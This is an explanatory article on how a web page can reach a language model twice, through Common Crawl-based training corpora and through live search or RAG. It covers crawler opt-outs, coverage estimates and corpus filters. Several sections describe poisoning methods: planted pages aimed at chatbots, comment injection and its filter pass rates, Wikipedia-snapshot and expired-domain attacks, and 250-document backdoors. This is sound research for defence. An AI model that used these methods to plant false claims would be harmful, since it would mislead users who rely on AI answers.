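# Shared web sources in language model training data and live search

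## How a web page can reach a language model twice

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Developers train it by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Most of that text comes from the web. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer and use the pages they find. One page can therefore reach a model twice, first as training text and then, months or years later, as a search result.

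If a model answers a question with its search tool switched off, and a search then finds a page with the same answer, the model may have learned the answer from that page or a copy of it in its training data. Treating the match as confirmation would then count one source twice.

### The text a model learns from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a language model on text called the pretraining corpus. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, describes this text as the whole web or at least a massive portion of it. Developers stop collecting text at a date called the training cutoff. A page that appears later cannot have shaped that model's weights, though it may shape the next model's.

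The largest free source of such text is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) reports that Elbaz had come to fear, while at Google, that the company's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". Common Crawl's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, makes a new pass about once a month, and anyone may download the result. Common Crawl put its November 2026 crawl at 2.2 billion pages.

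Common Crawl's director argued to Baack that running a crawler on this scale is hard, so researchers who need a billion pages before starting their work have good reason to use an existing collection. The use of Common Crawl in earlier models has since given researchers another reason to include it. BigScience, a research workshop that worked on open multilingual models in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version because leaving it out would have risked spoiling comparisons with those models.

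Many language models are trained on text from the same source, Common Crawl. It supplied more than 80% of the training text of GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of it, according to a Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites. Some newer open corpora come almost entirely from Common Crawl. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put its share at 97% of the documents available to Dolma 3, the corpus of the open Olmo models, and 100% for DCLM and FineWeb.

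Less is known about the training data of commercial models. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) call Common Crawl the foundation of most open and commercial pretraining datasets, but they work for Common Crawl, and outsiders can check little of the claim about commercial datasets. Baack notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, and leading companies increasingly keep the contents of their corpora secret.

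There is some indirect evidence that the secret corpora resemble the open ones. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often names occur in the open corpus of the OLMo-2 models, and used the counts to decide when other models should look something up. The method raised the accuracy of GPT-5-chat, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, by 8.7 points on one test of multi-step questions. This suggests that names rare in one corpus tend to be rare in the other, but it is far from proof that the two contain the same pages.

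Common Crawl is a sample of the web, though people often call it a copy. It takes some of the pages from each site, favours sites only a few links away from the rest of the web, and skips sites that forbid its crawler. Developers then filter the crawled pages, typically by language, blocked keywords, duplication and the score that an automatic classifier gives each text. Ostendorff notes in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) that these filters discard most of the pages. Paris and colleagues point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

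### How a search index differs from a crawl archive

A search engine also starts with a crawler. Google's guide for website owners divides the work into three stages. The crawler downloads pages. Google's software then analyses them and stores the information in the search index, a very large database. When somebody types a query, the software searches the index for matching pages and returns the ones it ranks as best and most relevant. Many pages don't get through all three stages, and Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or show any page, even one that follows all its rules.

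An index and an archive differ most in how they handle changes to web pages. Common Crawl does not alter its raw files after writing them, so its archive keeps each page as it was when crawled, even if the author later corrects or deletes it. A search engine has to return current pages, so its crawler keeps checking for new and updated ones. A false sentence can therefore remain in a training corpus after it has disappeared from search. A search may also easily turn up a sentence published last week that no model in use has been trained on.

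Google and Common Crawl also handle duplicate pages differently. Google groups pages with similar content and picks one, the canonical page, as the version it may show. Common Crawl does little curation and leaves most of that work to whoever builds a corpus from its archive. But Google's index and Common Crawl's archive both start with a crawler that fetches public pages, and some crawlers collect pages for both search and training.

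### Putting search results before a model

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching documents at the moment of a question and placing them in the model's input. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) sets out the standard version in three steps:

1. An embedding model, E, turns the question q and every document d in a collection into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The system computes a similarity score, sim(E(q), E(d)), for each document and keeps the k documents with the highest scores.
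3. It joins those k documents to the question and passes the whole to the language model, which writes the answer.

The score in the second step measures how close a document is to the question, not whether the document is true. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore states that RAG can improve factual grounding if the retrieved evidence is relevant and trustworthy.

When a chatbot searches the web, a search engine's index replaces the fixed collection, and the model writes the queries itself. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that may involve several rounds of searching, ranking and selection before an answer appears. The user then reads a finished answer, often with a few links. An odd mix of blogs and fringe forums would be a warning on an ordinary results page, but the finished answer hides it.

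### Memory and data poisoning

A model's parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it can state from its weights (also called parameters) alone, with no documents in its input. It does not change after training ends. Readers cannot rely on a model to name the page where it learned a claim, and *DenialRAG* (2026) lists provenance among the things that remain difficult for a model working from its weights alone. Memory is also patchy. Min and colleagues start from the observation that models have difficulty memorising facts about names that rarely appear in the corpus.

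Someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood can try to get it into the training text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's document collection separately, among attacks that work through the resources a model consults when in use. Lu and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that conventional data poisoning changes the model's weights, while poisoning a retrieval collection changes what the model reads when a question comes in and needs no retraining.

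Experiments tend to study either training or live search, not both. Graf and colleagues trace planted text from web comments into a corpus and then to the trained model. Guerra and colleagues publish pages for chatbots to find, and explicitly exclude training. Separating the two makes experiments cleaner, but a page on the open web can reach a model both ways. A planted page is one published so that AI systems will repeat a chosen claim. Its publisher can ask particular crawlers to stay away, but has every reason to let them all in.

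The amount of planted text needed is less clear for false facts than for other kinds of poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents compromised models of very different sizes to a similar degree, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents installed backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular pattern in the input. Getting a model to repeat a false statement, perhaps one that many true statements in the same corpus contradict, is a different task, and the figure of 250 does not apply to it.

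### Why a false document should clash with memory

Comparing memory with retrieved text is appealing because a model's memory draws on an enormous number of pages, and an attacker who slips one document into the search results has not changed it. One of Lu and colleagues' example questions is who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The answer is Greg Wise. A model trained on many cast lists should have that in memory, so a retrieved page that credits Hugh Grant should stand out.

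Attackers also have to consider this effect. *DenialRAG* describes a natural concern that a poisoned document that mentions the true answer may activate the model's memory of it and so weaken the attack. The paper's attack still names the true answer in order to deny it, so a conflict with the model's memory can at most hinder the attack and doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

Some defences rely on the model's own judgement. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes methods that prompt the model to evaluate retrieved documents while using them to write an answer, and warns that such methods may struggle to distinguish fact from misleading text. The model has little to judge a document by except its wording, the other retrieved documents and the model's own memory.

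A model's memory can help check a document only if that memory did not come from the document. If the same page supplied both the memory and the retrieved text, the two do not conflict, and a check that should have caught a false claim counts in its favour instead. Min and colleagues use a related check, which searches the pretraining corpus for passages that contain both names connected by a generated claim. If there are none, the system treats the claim as suspect and looks for documents. At the default setting, one passage is enough for the claim to pass, whether or not the passage is true. Min and colleagues acknowledge that such a passage does not guarantee the claim is correct, although the absence of any is a strong warning of fabrication.

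### The Ostrel umbrella

Suppose a small firm sells a folding umbrella, the Ostrel, which hardly anyone has written about. Its frame is steel, but someone publishes a new web page describing it as titanium.

On the search route, a search engine crawls the page and adds it to its index. A shopper asks a chatbot what the Ostrel's frame is made of. The chatbot runs a search, which returns the page and almost nothing else on the subject, and answers "titanium", with a link.

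On the training route, an archive's crawler fetches the same page, the page survives the filters, and a developer trains a new model on the resulting corpus. A shopper who asks this model the question with its search tool off may get the answer "titanium" again. But a single page about a rare product could easily leave no usable trace in the weights. The model is presumably more likely to answer "titanium" if other sites have copied the sentence.

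Suppose a careful engineer tests the new model by asking the question once without search and once with it, and the two answers match. An older model, trained before the page went up, had never learned about the steel frame. It could only have guessed from memory, so it would neither have contradicted the page nor supported it. A page that miscasts a well-known film, as in the Mr Willoughby example, has to outweigh a great many correct pages before a model will repeat its error from memory, but there are almost no other pages about the Ostrel to outweigh. For an obscure subject, training on the page therefore adds apparent support that would otherwise be missing.

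How concerning this is depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a page can get into both a training corpus and a search index. That depends on crawlers, filters and rankings, and one well-documented page would settle it. The second is how often this happens, which has to be measured, since the Ostrel page might be typical of new pages or unusual. The third is how much it means when the model's memory and the search result agree. Two reports that go back to one page count as one, but the model may also have learned the claim from other pages, and the value of its agreement depends on how much of its memory came from those.

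## Crawlers and licences that supply both training and search

OpenAI's GPTBot crawler collects text that may go into training, and its OAI-SearchBot crawler collects pages for ChatGPT's search results. Website owners can allow or refuse each one separately. If a site allows both, OpenAI says it may crawl the site once and use what it collects for both purposes.

PPC Land, a trade news site about digital marketing, dates this wording to 9 December 2025. OpenAI does not say how often it shares a crawl, and a fetched page can still fail a training filter or never rank in a search. But a crawler may fetch pages from a site that does not mention it, so an owner who has never heard of either crawler has in effect allowed both. If the page about the titanium Ostrel is on such a site, one fetch could supply both ChatGPT's search and the next model's training data.

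OpenAI's ChatGPT-User program opens pages in response to a user's request. OpenAI warns that a site's crawler rules may not apply to these visits, because a person started them. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's documentation applied the rules to ChatGPT-User as well until the December 2025 change. A site can therefore refuse both crawlers and still have its pages given to a model during a conversation.

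### What robots.txt can separate

Sites state their crawler rules in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the website. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, made it official in 2022. Each group of rules names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not fetch. A site that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but stay out of OpenAI's training data could write:

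```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

In a robots.txt rule, a slash stands for the whole site. The rules identify crawlers by name, so they can separate training from search only if the operator uses a different name for each. Compliance is also voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites one earlier study in which the major AI crawlers generally obeyed robots.txt and another that found only moderate compliance among AI bots.

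Even when a crawler complies with a site's refusal, its developer may be able to get the site's pages elsewhere. Refusing GPTBot does not block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so a developer can take the same page from Common Crawl's archive. A refusal also does not remove pages already in the archive or cover copies on other people's sites.

Robots.txt has lacked a standard way to let crawlers fetch a page but forbid its use in training. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, created its own signals for this, with separate settings for search indexing, AI answers and training. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* noted at the launch that nobody knew whether Google would comply.

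On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said they would read a shared training opt-out drafted by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Anthropic has started building support too. To opt out, a site writes an ordinary group of rules with `__usage_ai-training` in place of the crawler's name. Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027 and Google aims for early 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date.

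The new rule governs how a company uses a page after fetching it. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a training crawler that respects the rule will still request the page. A general rule addressed to all crawlers does not count as an opt-out, so on the day of the announcement no existing robots.txt file expressed the new preference. If the scheme is widely adopted, companies may have less reason to keep separate crawlers, because they could fetch everything with one crawler and sort the pages by permission afterwards.

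### Google's crawl and its two switches

Google's crawling system serves Search, Shopping, News, Gemini and other products, according to the *Changelog* for its crawler documentation. Google says it may use the data from one crawl several times, to spare sites repeat requests. In May 2025 its main crawler, Googlebot, made half of all the requests that Cloudflare counted from more than 30 AI and search crawlers, up from 30% a year earlier. No other crawler made nearly as many requests, and GPTBot made 7.7%, according to Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot*. These percentages include repeat visits, so they don't measure how much of the web each crawler covers.

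A site can limit some AI uses of its pages by disallowing Google-Extended in robots.txt. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. Google's ordinary crawlers collect the pages, and the rule controls how the company uses them.

Google-Extended covers both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. Grounding means supplying pages from the search index to a model as it answers. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training but keep grounding. Refusing Google-Extended does not affect ordinary search results or the AI-written answers in Google Search (AI Overviews and AI Mode).

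Google has begun to offer some site owners a separate switch for AI answers in Search. Google's *Search generative AI control* explains that the switch keeps a site out of these answers but does not affect training. By default, Google can use a site's pages both in AI Overviews and to train Gemini. Refusing only Google-Extended still leaves the pages available to AI Overviews, and using only the newer switch leaves them available for training.

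In May 2025, during the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, Eli Collins of Google DeepMind testified that Google could train its search AI on pages whose publishers had opted out of AI training. Google now tells site owners that Google-Extended limits training of the models that write AI answers in Search, but that opted-out pages may still help its search systems understand language.

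Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, gave Google a special regulatory status in search in October 2025, consulted on new rules in January 2026, and then required Google to let sites opt out of AI search features, according to Search Engine Journal. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that publishers had complained that the existing controls were all or nothing, and that keeping a page out of AI features reduced its visibility in ordinary search. The new switch addresses that complaint but does not change the shared crawl.

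### Microsoft and the smaller crawlers

Microsoft's existing rules date from 2023 and also combine search and training by default. *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* stated that a page without a NOCACHE or NOARCHIVE tag (a short instruction in the page's code) might appear in Bing Chat answers and might also help train the company's models.

From February 2027, Microsoft will treat training and grounding as separate choices. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a publisher that keeps its articles out of training but lets Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite them. A middle setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the service it sells to other businesses. Pages that state no preference will stay available for grounding.

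Because of that service, the search index and the model often belong to different companies. Microsoft, which sells the service, says that its grounding powers nearly every major AI assistant. Even if that is an overstatement, an assistant's developer may train on Common Crawl and buy search results from Microsoft. A page could then reach the model twice, although no single company had fetched it for both purposes.

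| Company | Can one fetch serve both uses? | Refuse training, keep live answers | Refuse live answers, keep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, if the site allows both crawlers | Yes, by refusing GPTBot | Yes, by refusing OAI-SearchBot |
| Google | Yes | In AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not in the Gemini app | In AI Overviews and AI Mode, where the new switch is available |
| Microsoft | Yes, for untagged pages | From February 2027 | From February 2027 |

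Other large operators separate training from search less clearly. Cloudflare describes Amazonbot as gathering data for both search and AI applications. It lists Applebot as mainly a crawler for Siri and Spotlight, Apple's voice assistant and search tool, with a possible role in AI development. These descriptions come partly from a volunteer list of crawlers, so they don't establish that Applebot has that role. Apple has a control like Google's, called Applebot-Extended, which doesn't fetch pages. Site owners use it to tell Apple whether it may train on pages that Applebot has collected.

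Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI use separate crawlers for training and search. Anthropic's ClaudeBot collects training text, and its Claude-SearchBot serves search. Meta uses Meta-ExternalAgent, which Cloudflare says likely collects training data, and Meta-WebIndexer for search. Using separate crawlers does not prove that a company keeps the collected pages separate.

### Licences that cover both uses

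A contract, like a shared crawl, can supply content for both training and search. In February 2024 Google signed an agreement with Reddit for direct access to its posts through a data feed. Google said the feed would help it both display Reddit content and train on it. Three months later OpenAI signed a deal for the same feed to bring recent Reddit posts into ChatGPT.

Reddit matters more here than a newspaper would because anyone can add to the text it licenses, whereas a newspaper's editors decide what goes into theirs. If a stranger posts that the Ostrel has a titanium frame, that sentence enters the licensed feed unless a moderator deletes it, regardless of robots.txt or which pages a crawler chooses. The deal shows that one supply of text can serve both training and search, but not how many posts end up in a model's memory or its answers.

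Technical SEO News, the trade site that published Sasson's article, reports that Meta's commercial terms of 30 October 2026 give Meta the right to crawl the websites of businesses that use its products and to train AI on them. The site advises owners to block Meta-ExternalAgent but allow Meta-WebIndexer, which would keep their websites in Meta's search and out of its training crawl.

### Search results written into training text

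In all these cases, a page reaches the model separately through training and through live search, and the two routes meet only when somebody asks a question. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) combines them earlier by putting search results into the pretraining corpus, to teach a model to search while it is still learning to predict text.

A small language model reads ordinary documents and marks places where a search would help, such as between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and the date. For each place, it writes a query using only the words that come before it, since a model answering a question would not have the later text either. A search program runs the query over Sphere, an index of 134 million web documents, and inserts the sentences that best match the query into the document. In the version built from Wikipedia, the queries and results come to 4.33 billion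 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads), more than the 4.01 billion from the articles themselves.

The model trains on the combined text, but the developers exclude the inserted results from its score:

L(θ) = − Σ 1[t ∉ R] · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ is the model's weights, x_t is the token at position t, and R is the set of positions that hold search results. The term 1[t ∉ R] is 1 outside the results and 0 inside them, so training rewards the model for using a retrieved sentence to predict the text that follows in the original document, but not for reproducing the sentence itself. The model would memorise a false sentence in the index less directly than one in a training document. The false sentence could still affect the weights, because the model learns how much to rely on retrieved sentences.

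Ponkshe and colleagues keep a search result only if it shares enough words with the passage that follows in the original document, which they use as a rough test of relevance. As a result, the search result and the document agree in many of the model's training examples and conflict in far fewer. This filter is closely relevant to double counting because a copy of the original page would pass it easily.

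The training corpus and the index also share a source. Sphere's documents come from Common Crawl, and so do those in DCLM-Edu, the larger of the two corpora in the experiments, which is a selection from DCLM. For one comparison, the researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and then had it search Wikipedia. They did this openly, and it was a fair way to match an earlier system, but it would be a poor test of whether a search result independently confirms what the model learned in training.

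Trained with this method, a model with 1.4 billion weights matched or beat a conventionally trained one with 3.3 billion on every knowledge-heavy task, given the same total computation. After further training on search examples, it was also more likely to follow a supplied document that contradicted established facts. This is useful when the document updates outdated information the model learned in training, but harmful when someone has planted the page to mislead. These are small research models, and the results do not show whether any commercial developer writes search results into its pretraining corpus.

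### Which sites refuse AI crawlers

Many sites now block crawlers, and these sites are not a random sample of the web.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using classifications from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers grade news sources by hand. They checked each site's robots.txt file for rules against 63 crawler names that AI services use. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

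The gap holds for each of the main training crawlers and controls. These are the shares of sites that refused them completely in May 2025:

| Name in robots.txt | What it governs | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI's training crawl | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Google-Extended | Gemini training and grounding | 43.7% | 3.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's training crawl | 42.2% | 3.0% |

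In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler. By January 2024, half of them did. The share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period to May 2025.

Misinformation sites are also more likely than reputable sites to have no robots.txt file, and crawlers may treat a missing file as permission. Among all working sites, with or without a file, 1,908 of 3,299 reputable sites (58%) disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 45 of 672 misinformation sites (7%).

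Site size may explain part of the difference, since larger sites have staff to maintain such rules. Of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that the researchers could reach, four refused an AI crawler. That is a far higher rate than among misinformation sites in general, though 14 sites are too few to support a firm conclusion.

A site can also have its server refuse a crawler's requests without relying on robots.txt, which Nottingham and Krishnan (2026), in *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*, class as an active mechanism. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting homepages under the name ClaudeBot. Nearly equal shares of reputable sites (24.8%) and misinformation sites (25.6%) refused the request. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The robots.txt figures record what owners have asked for, and they probably overstate the difference between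 the two groups in what crawlers can fetch.

News sites also block AI crawlers unusually often. In June 2025 Cloudflare found a robots.txt file at 3,816 of the 10,000 most popular domains, and only 312 of those files, about 8%, blocked GPTBot fully or partly. PPC Land cites a much higher figure, 35.7%, for the top 1,000 websites in August 2024. The two samples differ in date and size, but both rates are far below the rate among reputable news sites. On most subjects outside the news, most pages are probably open to every crawler.

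### How refusal changes the mix

Of the 3,971 working sites in this study, 672 (17%) are misinformation sites. If every crawler obeyed robots.txt and CCBot visited only the sites in this study, it could crawl about 1,760 reputable sites and 657 misinformation sites. This estimate applies the May 2025 refusal rates to the sites that have a robots.txt file. The misinformation share would rise to 27% because reputable sites refuse far more often.

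The real web does not have these proportions, and counting sites is a crude measure because one newspaper may publish more pages than a hundred small blogs. Developers' filters would change the mix further. Publishers that refuse crawlers may also license their text for training. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training corpus, so the 27% reflects which sites are open to the crawler, not what a model has learned.

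Search need not shift in the same way, because a site can disallow training crawlers and still allow Googlebot. A newspaper that does this stays in the search index but drops out of new training crawls, while a misinformation site that allows all crawlers stays in both. Misinformation would then make up a larger share of the pages open to both training and search than of the search index as a whole. In May 2025, 45% of reputable sites also disallowed ChatGPT-User, which makes live visits, although OpenAI no longer promises to obey that rule.

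Crawler access affects how to interpret a match between a model's memory and a search result. If the result comes from a newspaper that has refused training crawlers since 2023, the model is less likely to have learned a recent claim from that page, so the match is a little more likely to involve separate sources. If it comes from a site that admits every crawler, the model could well have learned the claim from that page. The risk of counting the same source twice is therefore higher for open sites, which also tend to be less reliable.

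However, the newspaper's refusal protects only its own copy. If a site that allows training crawlers reprints the article, a crawler can collect the reprint while a search returns the original. A check that compared only web addresses would treat the two copies as separate sources.

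## From a published page to a training corpus

A page that a crawler has permission to fetch may still never reach a model. Software must first find the page, choose it over others, download it and extract its text, and the text must then pass several filters. Researchers can follow most of these stages for Common Crawl and the open corpora built from it. OpenAI, Google and other companies with their own crawlers publish much less about how they choose pages.

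### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl can only fetch addresses it already knows. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, replied to Hugo (2023) in the public mailing list thread *Mixture of questions* that these addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Common Crawl stores them in a database, which includes addresses the crawler has never tried to fetch.

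Each crawl then takes a sample. Answering Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, Nagel explained that every registered domain gets its own quota of pages, and that the domain's rank by harmonic centrality sets the size of the quota. Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain is to the rest of the web, counted in links. The standard formula for a domain x is:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over all other domains y

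Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain that links straight to x adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing. One link from a well-connected domain therefore raises the score a lot, because every domain that links to that domain is then at most two links from x.

If the page about the titanium Ostrel is on a new site that nobody links to, Common Crawl may never find it. On a popular site, the page is easier to find and the site has a larger quota, but the page may still be left out because even a large quota can cover only a tiny fraction of a very large site. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (2022), Nagel recalled discussing with Gil Elbaz, Common Crawl's founder, whether it made sense to crawl a few hundred thousand YouTube pages at all, since they were a "ridiculously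 small fraction" of the site.

The crawler also estimates how often each page changes, and returns less and less often to pages that stay the same. Common Crawl (2026) points out that this makes it hard to state how much of any one site is covered, because the latest crawl may lack pages that earlier crawls include. A developer who uses only the latest crawl could miss the Ostrel page, while one who combines several years of crawls would have it.

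Crawls do pick up many new pages. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the May 2026 crawl held 2.16 billion pages, and that 668 million of them (31%) had addresses no earlier crawl had visited. Estimating the chance that a crawl would include the Ostrel page requires a different figure, the share of all new pages that the crawl caught. That share is much harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the web to compare with.

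### Estimating coverage with an urn

Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, estimate coverage without the missing list by comparing an archive's crawls with one another. They treat the pages a crawler could reach as N balls in an urn. Between one crawl and the next, a share α of the balls stays in the urn and new balls replace the rest. Each crawl draws a random share c of the balls, which is its coverage.

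Take a page that appears in one crawl. For it to appear again in a crawl Δt rounds later, it must still exist, which has probability α^Δt, and the crawler must draw it again, which has probability c. The expected share of the first crawl's pages that turn up in the later one, called containment, is therefore:

g(Δt) = c · α^Δt

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log g = log c + Δt · log α. For many pairs of crawls, the researchers plot the logarithm of the overlap against the time between the two crawls. The slope of the line is log α, which gives α. The line's value at Δt = 0 is log c, which gives c, the overlap that two independent crawls would have if they ran at the same moment.

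For 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021, the method gave a coverage of 0.46 and an annual survival rate of 0.73. Two crawls a year apart would then share about a third of their pages (0.46 × 0.73 = 0.34). The line fitted well, but the model assumes that the crawler is equally likely to draw every page. The paper notes that real crawls favour well-connected pages.

Paris and colleagues tested that assumption on 51 Common Crawl crawls from 2020 to 2025, counting domains instead of pages. They measured both containment and the running count of distinct domains across successive crawls. The two measurements gave different values, but they would have agreed if a single α and c described every domain. Containment suggested a stable web because it mostly reflects domains that keep coming back, while the running count suggested faster change because it mostly reflects new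 arrivals.

They fixed the mismatch by dividing the urn in two. A core, with share κ of the domains, never disappears, and every crawl catches all of it. The remaining domains form a shell with its own coverage c_s and survival rate α_s. Containment becomes:

g(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ) · c_s · α_s^Δt

As the gap between crawls grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the overlap levels off at κ. Both measurements now put κ at about 0.4. This figure is approximate, partly because the formula is slightly inexact. Under the model's definitions, the overlap should level off at the core's share of a crawl, which is slightly higher than the core's share of the urn because each crawl takes the whole core but only part of the shell.

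Paris and colleagues also give Common Crawl a domain-level coverage of about 0.78, without saying which version of the model that number comes from. It does not mean that Common Crawl has a 78% chance of catching a new page.

A domain counts as covered if the crawler fetches a single page from it, so YouTube counts as fully covered. The pool used to estimate coverage also contains only the domains that the crawler would consider visiting. The May 2026 crawl reached 33.9 million domains, so a coverage of 0.78 implies a pool of roughly 43 million. Common Crawl's map of links for March to May 2026 contains 118.8 million domains, most of which would then be outside the pool. A new site that no one has linked to would be missing from both the pool and the map.

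The 0.78 is also an average. Even after the split, the two measurements give somewhat different coverage for the shell, which Paris and colleagues take as a sign that the shell is not uniform. A page on a little-known new site is probably in the part that the crawler covers worst. Paris and colleagues also fitted the same two-part model to individual pages of the German university sites, where the core shrank to 0.06 and the coverage was 0.51. That archive uses a different crawler, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a figure for domains is a poor guide to the coverage of pages.

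### Turning web pages into training text

Common Crawl stores a page's code as the server sends it and does not run its scripts, so it misses any text that appears only after a script has run. Corpus builders then use a program to extract the plain text and remove menus and other boilerplate. The Dolma 3 and DCLM teams both used Resiliparse for this step.

Graf and colleagues followed test pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, which work in three steps:

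1. Simple rules remove pages from blocked addresses, as well as pages with an unusual length, odd-looking words, too many symbols or too much repetition.
2. A language classifier keeps pages to which it gives more than a 65% probability of being English. The page must also contain at least two very common English words.
3. A quality classifier scores each page, and the page stays if it beats a threshold that depends on its topic.

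None of these steps checks whether a page is true. In one test, the researchers added a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia and that this explains why people there do "crazy stunts". The page passed every filter, because the filters select for fluent English on ordinary pages.

Corpus builders also remove duplicates. This did not affect whether Graf and colleagues' test pages stayed in the corpus, but it matters for a claim that spreads by copying. If ten sites reprint the Ostrel page exactly, deduplication may leave one copy, but if they reword it or put the sentence inside longer articles of their own, all ten could stay in.

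Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues imitated this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tried it on 300 pages that contained a claim that one company was better than a rival, and the claim survived in 65.3% of them. Strings of random characters, which other kinds of attack rely on, survived in only 1.2% of pages. Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against strange-looking text than against ordinary false sentences.

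Rewriting also makes double counting harder to detect, because the corpus may describe the Ostrel's titanium frame in words that appear on no web page. An engineer who searched the corpus for the exact sentence from a search result would find nothing, and might conclude that the model learned the claim elsewhere.

### How often added text gets through

Early research on planted training text concentrated on sources an attacker could pick in advance. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that an edit made to Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot could stay in the snapshot even if volunteers soon reversed it. They also showed that some datasets listed web addresses whose domains had expired, so anyone could buy the domains and change what the addresses delivered. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf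 and colleagues studied the rest of the web, particularly pages where strangers can add comments.

They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the altered pages through text extraction and the filters. They split the chance of inclusion into three parts:

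P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The result is about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the figures for the separate stages multiply to 0.13%.) Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would still be more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. That comparison assumes that somebody has added text to every page with comments.

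The first factor, 0.034, is probably too high for a stranger without accounts on the sites, because it counts every page that shows comments. In a separate count of pages with comments, only 23% had forms that accept comments from unregistered users. Counting only those would lower the 0.13% to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues warn that some sites may have protections not visible in the archived page. They also tested one set of filters, and another developer's could be stricter or looser.

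Advertisements are another way to put text on somebody else's page, but the researchers found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the archive. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a script fills when a person opens the page. The researchers then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs scripts. Most of the adverts appeared, but in separate frames that text extraction does not read, and none of the text outside those frames came from an advertiser.

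The Ostrel page's author owns the whole page, so the first factor doesn't apply and some of the others change. But the estimate for this page also has to include the chance of being crawled. The comment estimate leaves that out, because Graf and colleagues calculated their 0.13% from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched.

| Stage | Text added in comments | A page its author owns |
|---|---|---|
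| Crawler fetches the page | Already true of every page in the sample | Unknown |
| Author can put text on the page | 3.4% | 100% |
| Extraction keeps the text | 71.9% | Probably higher, as it is the main text |
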